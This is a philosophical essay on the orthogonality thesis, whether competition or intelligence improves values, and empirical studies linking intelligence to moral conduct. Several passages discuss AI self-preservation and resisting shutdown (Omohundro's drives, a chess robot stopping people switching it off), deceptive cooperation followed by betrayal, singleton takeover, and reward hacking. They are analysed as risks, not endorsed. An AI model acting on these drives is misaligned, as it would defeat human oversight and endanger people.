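Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that a capable mind with bad or trivial goals is possible. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is about difficulty, and holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no complication beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not imply that we could easily give a superintelligence any goal we liked in practice. He thinks a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which suggests that some goals might turn up more often than others.

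The name "orthogonality thesis" can be confusing because statisticians sometimes use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals can add to the confusion. It could mean either that high intelligence rules out very few goals, or that learning that an agent is highly intelligent should hardly change our expectations about its goals. His argument supports the first reading but not the second, just as knowing the carmaker's range of paints does not let us predict what buyers will order.

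### Two kinds of intelligence

The thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence, which Müller and Cannon reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when interpreted charitably, but that "intelligence" then has a different meaning in each. The premise about control refers to general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, only much greater. The premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

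They then use the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they see no reason to believe that it is compatible with every goal. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about whether that was worth doing and decide to stop, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If the meaning is instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine would escape human control. Today's best chess programs far surpass any human player, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about more than the game and work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off.

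Müller and Cannon think a machine able to step back this far should also be able to question its goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who worry about AI expect that it might think of bribing its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but they do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

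Häggström replies that a thought might be accessible to the program in two ways. The program might be able to consider whether the thought is true, or to conclude that it is. A superintelligent program could consider any thought that we can. But if "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", then nothing is more important than winning, and an intelligent program would not conclude that anything else was. If the phrase refers to another standard, such as human welfare, the program might again react with "Yes, but so what".

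Häggström concludes that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. The thoughts that make the program dangerous are all about how to win. The comparison with the general supports him, because when she gives up a battle, her final goal is still to win the war and only her means change. Her example shows that instrumental intelligence can be very broad, but not that breadth brings an ability to discover better final goals.

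Müller and Cannon consider the view that reflecting on final goals achieves nothing because no goal is better than any other. They say that someone who holds this view can call human extinction a risk only according to his own ethics, and cannot even discuss whether he is right. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical about moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

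### Whether an agent would want to change its goals

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence might sometimes reflect on its final goals, but he doubts that it would often change them. Suppose someone asks a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. At that point, its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce. A machine that cared about ecosystems would usually make fewer paperclips, so the maximiser keeps its goal.

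The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer makes his view hard to test, because if a machine ever abandoned its goal after thinking about ethics, he could always say that we had misdescribed the goal.

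Dung's answer avoids this problem. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, and it allows the agent to have any ability, including the ability to reason about morality. A good defence lawyer could write an excellent speech for the prosecution without wanting her client convicted. A superintelligence might likewise be able to make a devastating case against its own goal without being moved to give it up. Müller and Cannon therefore need to show that the ability to reassess goals comes with a motive to replace bad ones.

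People revise their goals, which is Müller and Cannon's best evidence. Häggström suggests that this is partly because people don't know what their final goals are, so they try different ones until something feels right. Bostrom adds that people sometimes change their values on purpose. For example, a couple who don't particularly like children now may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. A machine with a similar mixture of vague and conflicting aims might change a great deal when it reflected on them. Whether it changed for the better would depend on its original aims.

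Even a machine with one clear goal can have a motive to change it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will create a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

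Miller and colleagues describe a less far-fetched case. A paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was strong enough. So it rewrites its goals to give their desires the same weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so they can verify the change. It therefore no longer wants to turn them into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

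This works only if the machine expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and they can see at least partly what it wants. A machine that was already by far the most powerful agent around would usually have no reason to make the change. Miller and colleagues therefore think these cases refute a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any intelligence can go with any goal in every environment. The cases don't refute a weaker version, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

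In the programmers' case, intelligence leads the machine to adopt kinder values without any insight into ethics. It adopts them because of who holds power over it, so if its makers were gangsters, the same reasoning could lead it to share their desires. The machine might also make itself vengeful to deter attacks.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, the opposite view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her own "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

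Her most direct argument is that the form of an agent's values depends on its intelligence. Simple agents tend to have incoherent preferences, and someone who notices this can exploit them through a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose them money. More intelligent agents will tend to remove such inconsistencies. But Bostrom's discussion of a similar problem with inconsistent beliefs suggests that an agent may have little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker.

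Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, which is odds of 1 to 3. Dan gives rain twice those odds, 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. But he cares half as much about everything that happens to him in the rain as Carla does about what happens to her. The table gives the value each of them places on each outcome.

| | Carla | Dan |
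|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 25% | 40% |
| Umbrella, rain | 8 | 4 |
| Umbrella, dry | 4 | 4 |
| No umbrella, rain | −8 | −4 |
| No umbrella, dry | 8 | 8 |
| Average with umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Average without umbrella | 4 | 3.2 |

Each average is the value in the rain times the chance of rain, plus the value on a dry day times the chance of a dry day. For Carla, taking the umbrella is worth (0.25 × 8) + (0.75 × 4), or 5. Both of Dan's averages are four fifths of Carla's, so he also takes an umbrella. They would also agree on any other choice that depended on the weather, as long as Dan valued every outcome in the rain half as much as Carla did. Someone who watched only their choices could not tell whether Dan differed from Carla in both his beliefs and his values, or in neither.

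Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, it would be surprising if values were completely independent of it. She admits this is weaker than her argument about coherence. One problem is that learning can make Dan and Carla act differently. Suppose weather records convince Dan that the chance of rain is only 25%. With his values unchanged, taking the umbrella is now worth 4 to him and going without it is worth 5, so he leaves it at home while Carla still takes hers. So when evidence can correct a belief, we have some way to tell it apart from a value. Taylor's point is stronger for beliefs that no evidence will ever settle.

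She has another argument, based on how concepts change. An agent has to describe its goal in terms of things it thinks exist. As it becomes more intelligent, it may find that those things do not exist or are not what it thought. Suppose a machine wants a bell on Earth and a bell on a distant, moving planet to ring at the same moment. It then learns from the theory of relativity that whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on how the observer is moving. It could adopt the point of view of someone on Earth or on the other planet, or it could abandon the goal. Relativity implies that the machine's old goal was confused, but not which new goal it should adopt.

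Taylor thinks that no general method satisfactorily translates old goals into new concepts. If she is right, a machine's intelligence affects its values without determining them. But the effect may often be small. A physics student who learns that tables are mostly empty space still eats lunch at a table, and a paperclip is still a piece of bent wire after we learn what wire is made of. One reader of *The Obliqueness Thesis* argued that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any coherent goal that it expressed in accurate terms. If so, the claim about possibility holds even if Taylor has refuted the stronger claim about difficulty.

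Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, while the same reader suspected 60 degrees. She concedes that she does not know exactly what question she is answering with that number. The machine with the bells had to change its goal, but nothing made the new goal kinder. Taylor also says that her thesis does not imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good.

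### One case and many

A single possible Caligula would refute the claim that high intelligence guarantees good values, but high intelligence might still make good values much more likely. We cannot learn how likely from thought experiments, because the writer chooses what the imagined mind wants. Gibbard decided what his Caligula would want, and Bostrom could have written about a superintelligence that wanted to cure malaria. Both beings could be possible even if one were a million times more common than the other. Which kinds of mind appear depends on how they come into existence, for example on what their designers want and how well they achieve it. Nick Land replies that competition favours some goals over others. His claim is about which minds will last, so imagining a paperclip maximiser cannot refute it.

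## Whether the values that survive competition are better

Nick Land's reply changes the question from which minds are possible to which minds last. Someone who infers good values from capability could build on it like this:

1. Competition between agents favours certain values.
2. So the most capable agents will tend to hold those values.
3. Values that win in competition are better than values that lose.
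4. So the most capable agents will tend to have better values.

People can watch which values spread to test the factual claim that competition favours certain values, but a record of which values won cannot establish the evaluative claim that those values are better.

### What almost any agent has reason to do

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, avoid damage, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", even if nobody programs them in. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that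 a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Each copy will still usually try to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

Bostrom calls a similar claim the instrumental convergence thesis. A few intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, because it could always use them to recount the paperclips.

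Bostrom also describes exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Another example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

These goals are useful to both a nurse and a burglar, so pursuing them isn't evidence of good values. Good behaviour can also be a means to some other goal. Bostrom allows that a machine built to calculate the digits of pi might find that helping people was the best way to get more digits. It would kill them as soon as it expected that to yield more digits.

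### Intelligence as the only stable end

Land thinks survival, resources and intelligence are the only final goals that matter, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom treat them as means to some further goal. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land rejects orthogonality, which he describes as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", or come from outside it. He thinks nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating things that began as means. For example, a taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find calories, and people now enjoy sweetness even in drinks without calories.

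Intelligence is the most general means to an end, since it improves all other means. Land argues that an AI devoted to increasing its own intelligence will outcompete one that has to serve an outside goal. He concludes that the pursuit of more intelligence is the only stable end.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends a more careful version. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that its goal would probably not last through training, self-modification and competition. The machine would have to keep its idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changed, reject changes that made its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that pursued capability directly. All of this would put it at a disadvantage, and even a small disadvantage can decide a close race.

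The essay's argument does not quite support its title. The strong form of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is about how difficult it is to build an agent with a given goal. An argument about which agents win does not contradict it, because an agent can be easy to build and still lose to others.

The essay also states that "Superintelligence does not imply Friendliness" and that a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. If the essay's factual argument is right, the value that survives competition is the growth of intelligence, but a person who thinks kindness matters more has no reason yet to call that an improvement.

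The essay offers mixed evidence from human history. It suggests that intelligence can broaden a simple drive, as when an urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the cosmic microwave background. But it also mentions birth control and monasteries. A monk who keeps his vow of celibacy will have no children, so intelligence can also lead people to values that biological selection does not favor. This is a problem for a theory that selection determines what intelligent beings end up wanting, though monastic values can also spread by teaching.

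### Using a means without valuing it

An agent can pursue something as a means without wanting it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could spend a thousand years studying physics and collecting energy before making any paperclips. The essay accepts this but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up over time.

Suppose one machine's only goal is growth, and it increases its resources by 10% a year. Its rival's goal is to make paperclips, and it uses up a hundredth of each year's gain protecting that goal, so it grows by 9.9%. If they start equal, the first machine will be about 10% larger after 100 years and about two and a half times as large after 1,000. Whether the paperclip maximiser loses depends on how long the competition lasts and how much size matters.

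The machine that values intelligence for its own sake may also have a handicap, because it has a motive to keep getting smarter after the extra intelligence has stopped being useful. The paperclip maximiser would stop at that point and put the resources it saved into defence. Competition rewards intelligence only as far as it is useful, so it doesn't necessarily reward wanting as much as possible.

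One reader of the essay objected that ants are enormously successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

Another reader argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that isn't useful enough to justify the energy it uses. The eventual winners might be self-copying space probes that, like locusts, are just clever enough to spread and consume whatever they reach. Others replied that intelligence also brings energy in, as it has for humans, and that numbers are little use to an army with a bad strategy. Both effects are real, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure which would be larger. The essay does name evidence that would count against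 its argument, including agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence.

### A winner that ends the competition

Selection works only while there are rivals. Bostrom calls an agent a "singleton" if it faces no significant opposition and can decide by itself what happens to the world. If a paperclip maximiser got far enough ahead to disable every competitor, it would no longer matter that another kind of agent would have won if the competition had lasted longer. The maximiser would also have its usual reason to keep its goal.

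The essay calls this possibility "the real crux". It replies that a singleton could not retire, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but a singleton could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, just as a dictator may need a large secret police to stay in power without valuing police work.

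The essay's other reply is better. Real neural networks are messy, so a machine's goal might drift even if the machine tried to protect it. But without rivals to put the wrong kind of drift at a disadvantage, there is no particular reason to expect the goal to drift towards more intelligence rather than, for example, a desire for staples.

### How knowledge and values evolved together

Land describes a contest between future machines. Living things have already been through a very long contest, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper by Francis Heylighen, describes how it affected their values.

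An animal cannot learn from a poisonous berry that kills it. Animals have therefore evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, which the evolutionary theorist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit the berry out before the poison can act. The taste is both a prediction that the food may cause illness and a value judgment that the food is bad. Selectors that evolved later, such as the ability to imagine pain, let an animal avoid a thorn bush without stepping into it first.

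Heylighen thinks that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check, and the real world has even more possibilities. He concludes that a mind with one rigid goal would be too inflexible to carry out the plans that Omohundro and Bostrom worry about, so he rejects instrumental convergence. He also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

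Heylighen's chess example partly undermines his argument. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they play superbly by examining only promising moves. Heylighen can answer that such shortcuts are specific to the problem and do not carry over to the wider world. But a paperclip maximiser, which would also need to ignore most of what it saw, could do so by attending to whatever affected the supply of paperclips. So even if an intelligent agent needs values to guide its attention, those values need not be varied or humane.

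Heylighen's paper is more helpful in explaining why different kinds of selection produce different values. Organisms that competed for scarce food and mates evolved a basic selfishness, and some social animals formed hierarchies in which the strongest eats first. AI systems spread when users find them useful, so Heylighen expects them to be submissive rather than domineering. He admits that submissiveness has its own dangers, such as chatbots encouraging people's delusions because people like being agreed with.

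His reassurance depends on what developers actually reward. The paper discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted. If training rewarded a system for appearing to finish its tasks, the values that training favoured might not be useful to anybody.

### Whether evolution has a direction

Land's claim is appealing partly because life began with single cells and now includes humans. If evolution has always pushed towards greater complexity and intelligence, we might expect it to keep doing so.

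Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life could become more complex without any push towards complexity. Life began close to the least complexity a living thing can have, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. He compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk will eventually fall into the gutter, even if each step is as likely to take him towards the wall.

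Suppose 1,000 lineages start at complexity level 0, and each moves up or down one level at random in every period, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. After 100 periods, the average level will be about 7.5, and the most complex lineage will probably have reached level 30 or higher. But the most common level will probably still be near 0. This resembles the real world, where bacteria still far outnumber animals.

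The palaeontologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to gain complexity than to lose it, wherever they start. One test to distinguish the two is whether the minimum rises, and the survival of very simple bacteria suggests that for life as a whole it has not. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants in lineages well above the minimum. When McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals, he found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

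Some lineages have changed more consistently. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which looks like a driven trend. But a trend in one lineage does not show that evolution as a whole favours large brains, and most animals have survived without them.

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that complexity, in the sense of having more kinds of parts, tends to increase even without selection. Parts that start out alike accumulate different random changes, much as identical houses on a new street gradually stop matching. If they are right, evolution does have a direction. But this part of the trend comes from accident rather than competition, so it doesn't support the view that complex beings earned their place by winning.

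### The arithmetic of selection

Even if Land is right about which values will win, the claim that those values are better still needs an argument, and the mathematics of selection does not contain one.

Suppose that 1% of a population has an inherited trait, and that its owners leave 10% more offspring than everyone else. If *p* is the trait's share of the population in one generation, its share in the next is

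*p′* = 1.1*p* / (1 + 0.1*p*).

This rule multiplies the trait's odds by 1.1 each generation. The odds start at 1 to 99. Since 1.1 to the 50th power is about 117, they reach about 117 to 99 after 50 generations, so the trait has grown from 1% of the population to about 54%.

The trait might be a readiness to feed orphans or a readiness to kill other parents' young, as male lions often do when they take over a pride. The equation is the same in both cases because its only inputs are the trait's starting share and the size of its advantage.

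Now suppose that conditions change, and those without the trait leave 10% more offspring. After another 50 generations, the trait will be back at 1%. If success in competition made a value better, a readiness to feed orphans would have improved for 50 generations and then got worse for 50, although those who had it wanted the same thing throughout.

T. H. Huxley made a similar point in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He blamed much of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

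Huxley accepted that our moral feelings evolved, but he pointed out that our immoral ones did too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution may explain how we came to have both, but it gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. He concluded that moral progress depends on resisting the process that rewards the strong at the expense of the weak.

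That last step also needs a moral premise, since a value is not good merely because selection works against it. Selection would also work against a taste for poisonous mushrooms, for example. Huxley opposed the struggle for existence because he already cared about the people who lose it.

### When winning is evidence

An inference from a trait's success to its goodness is easiest to miss when the trait is attractive. A reader commenting on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, another LessWrong post, discusses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The reader suggests that for agents who know only this game, cooperation is "a moral truth and convergent value".

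Cooperation can succeed there. Suppose each player scores 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both betray, while a lone betrayer scores 5 and the victim 0. Over ten rounds, two players who cooperate until betrayed will score 30 each, and two constant betrayers will score 10 each. But two shopkeepers who agree to keep prices high are playing the same game, and their cooperation succeeds at their customers' expense. And if the game lasts only one round, betrayal scores higher whatever the other player does, so by the comment's reasoning betrayal would be the moral truth.

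Success is better evidence of good values when the competition rewards something good. If people can move freely between towns, and choose the ones where they and their neighbours are treated well, the towns that grow will tend to have better customs. We can then infer something about a town's values from its growth, because we know why people move there and already think that treating people well is good. We could not draw the same conclusion about a town that grew by capturing slaves.

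Natural selection does not guarantee that the values that survive it are better. In Street's Darwinian dilemma and the other debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss, its influence on our values is a reason to doubt them. Someone who thinks values are better for having survived has to explain why the same history should make us trust them more.

### The source of value and the measure of it

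In the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, its author argues that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", while a universe of increasing intelligence, complexity and agency is "the only process we know that can generate new value".

Without minds there would be no friendship, music or science, and if only intelligence can produce more of them, people who value them have a strong reason to preserve it. But this makes intelligence valuable because of what it produces. To conclude that more intelligent beings have better values, the author needs the further premise that whatever is the source of value is also the measure of it.

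That premise is false in ordinary cases. Surgeons developed much of modern plastic surgery while treating soldiers wounded in the First World War, but nobody judges an operation by how much it contributes to war. Intelligence also produced thumbscrews and nerve gas. If its products were all good because of their source, those would be good too, so we need another standard to judge what it produces.

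When another commenter asked what "value" meant, the author replied, with a smiley, that it means the most intelligent agent available judges that there are interesting things there. Taken seriously, this makes the conclusion true by definition. It also has the odd result that a universe of paperclips might be full of value if the most intelligent agent available is a paperclip maximiser.

Land has a different reason for putting intelligence first. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone killed. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means placing some fixed value above thought, and that anyone who defends the refusal by reasoning has already accepted the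 authority of reason.

Relying on reason to make a decision doesn't commit anyone to wanting as much reason as possible. A walker can trust her compass and still care more about getting home than about owning a better compass. Gandhi could reason well enough to see that a pill with unknown effects on his values might lead him to kill people.

Land adds that a superior mind would solve any problem better, so our priority should be to create superior minds. This assumes that the superior mind would work on our problem. Gandhi's problem was how to free India without violence. If the pill removed his objection to violence, he might find a brilliant way to free India, but he would no longer be working on his original problem.

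## Measurements in people and in AI models

Researchers have tested whether more intelligent people behave better and whether larger AI models come closer to human moral judgements. Any such study has to score both capability and values, and scoring values requires first deciding which ones are better. The conclusion therefore depends partly on a moral assumption that researchers cannot test with the study's data.

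Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 people in Britain for *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (2007) and found that those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely to be vegetarian at thirty. The odds were 38% higher for each additional 15 or so IQ points. Readers who think eating meat is wrong can take this as evidence that intelligence improves people's values, while those who think it is permissible can accept the same figures and see only a difference in diet.

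Most studies use a less controversial standard, such as counting violence as bad. But a score for bad behaviour can also include things like poor planning, which is a lack of capability rather than a bad value. When it does, part of the correlation between capability and the score comes from measuring capability twice.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation measures how closely two traits go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some psychologists count 0.3 as large for their field. Suppose that intelligence and kindness had a correlation of 0.3, and that both followed bell curves. If we split people into a more intelligent half and a less intelligent half, about 60% of the more intelligent half would also be in the kinder half. With no correlation, the share would be 50%. For a correlation of *r*, the share is

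1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians. For 0.3, this comes to 0.597.

A correlation of this size would help us predict the average kindness of a large group but would be a poor guide to any one person. People whose intelligence is three standard deviations above average, a level roughly one in 740 people reach, would on average be 0.9 standard deviations kinder than the general population. Yet about one in six of them would still be less kind than the average person.

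### Intelligence and antisocial traits

In 1941, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed good intelligence among the marks of a psychopath. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 94 studies with 46,784 participants to see how these traits and some related disorders vary with intelligence. The results are evidence about values only if people who score higher for psychopathy or antisocial disorders have worse values.

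They found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so more intelligent people were, on average, very slightly less psychopathic. For this and some of their other results, the table shows what share of the more intelligent half of people would be in the upper half on each trait if the traits followed bell curves.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share of the more intelligent half in the upper half on the trait |
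|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | 48% |
| Charm, grandiosity and manipulation | +0.14 | 54% |
| Lack of remorse and empathy | −0.16 | 45% |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | 46% |

The result for remorse and empathy is the most relevant to values, and it slightly favours the view that intelligent people have better values. The result for charm and manipulation favours the opposite view, but it was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers analysed verbal and nonverbal intelligence separately.

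A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covers 143 studies, including some of the same ones. The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cold and manipulative attitude to other people. The correlation with intelligence was about −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for each of the other two, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. So people inclined to manipulate others are apparently about as intelligent as anyone else.

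The author also pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people. Most of the studies had correlations of around −0.1, but the pooled correlation was −0.32. This may be because each study covered too narrow a range of people. A single prison, for example, has few inmates with very low psychopathy scores, so the correlation there may be weaker than in a broader sample. But pooling can also create a correlation. If the inmates of one institution are both more psychopathic and less educated than those of another, the combined data will show a negative correlation even if there is none within either institution. The author gave more weight to the full meta-analysis, which seems right.

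The evidence on violence and crime is a little stronger. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, February 2026) reports on a meta-analysis by Ángel Romero-Martínez, Carolina Sarrate-Costa and Luis Moya-Albiol, which found correlations of −0.09 to −0.20 between IQ and aggressive behaviour among 33,118 people. Differences in income and education did not seem to explain the link. *Intelligence as a protective factor against offending* (Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues, 2016) combined 15 studies that followed people over time. Among those at high risk of offending, the odds of not offending were 2.3 times as high for the more intelligent. For example, if half of the less intelligent people in this group offended, about 30% of the more intelligent would. In the low-risk group, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

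These findings support the claim that more intelligent people are somewhat less likely to hurt others, but they are weaker evidence that intelligent people have better values. Romero-Martínez and his colleagues found that low intelligence is associated mainly with reactive, or impulsive, violence and less with planned violence. A man who punches a stranger in a queue and regrets it by the evening may have the same values as one who keeps his temper, and differ only in self-control.

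Psychopathy tests have a similar problem, because they count impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals as well as callousness. In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, the negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy came mainly from the items on impulsive and criminal behaviour. Intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction, so studies that rely on court records could make intelligent people look more law-abiding than they are.

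Even if we ignore these problems, the correlation for psychopathy gives little reason to expect a superhuman mind to have unusually good values. If the trend continued in a straight line far beyond the human range, which nobody has evidence for, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would probably be about 0.7 standard deviations below average in psychopathy. Roughly a quarter of ordinary people score that low.

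### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments on cooperation have found larger effects. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, put people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. The groups then played games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by betraying in any single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The results are evidence about values only if we assume that cooperating is better than betraying.

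*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the more intelligent groups and declined in the less intelligent ones.

However, a selfish player also has reason to cooperate if the game is likely to last. Suppose the scores are again 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual betrayal and 5 for a lone betrayer. After every round, there is a 75% chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 12 points (4 × 3) against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then never again. A player who always betrays can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining three, for a total of 8.

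If the chance of another round is only 25%, the game lasts one and a third rounds on average, so constant cooperation earns 4 points and constant betrayal earns about 5.3. A clever egoist would cooperate in the longer game and betray in the shorter one.

The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When the researchers made the game likely to end sooner, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. If intelligence had made people care more about their partners, we would expect at least some of the difference to remain. In the 2019 version, agreeable people, who tend to be warm and considerate, also cooperated more, but this effect soon faded. The effect of intelligence lasted, probably because intelligent players were better at seeing how betrayal would hurt them later.

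Cooperation also depends on what players know about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told participants how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. The researchers also used a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. In one version, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, and players coordinated less. So intelligent people may cooperate very well with one another and still be worse at treating people well when they consider them less able.

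### The conduct of ethics professors

Moral knowledge may be a better thing to test than general intelligence. If it improves conduct, people who study ethics for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. They also checked some of these behaviours directly.

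The researchers had to assume that it is better to vote or give to charity, for example, but they also asked the professors what they thought was right, so that they could compare the professors' conduct with the professors' own standards. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not detectably different from those in the other groups. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both comparison groups on any of the eight matters.

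In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This is weak evidence about professors, since nobody knows who took the books.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's results count against the view that moral expertise makes people much better, but they have limits. Ethicists may have learned to notice wrongs that are hard to give up, such as eating meat, and would then need unusual willpower to behave better than others. People who struggle to be good may also be drawn to ethics, in which case the ethicists might have behaved worse without it. Everyone in the survey was a professor, so the study provides little evidence about differences between more and less intelligent people in general. Most of the ethicists probably cared about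 acting well, but knowing more ethics did not seem to make them care enough to act differently.

### Scientists under Nazism

Dung discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists and other intellectuals supported the Nazis. Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. He adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the German population. This could suggest that their intellect helped them see how evil Nazism was.

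The assumption that it was right to oppose Nazism is about as secure as any in ethics, but the historical evidence is less clear. An April 1933 law removed most Jews from the civil service, including the universities. Many of the scientists who left, such as Max Born, had lost their posts or were in danger. They did not need exceptional moral insight to see that a government persecuting them was bad.

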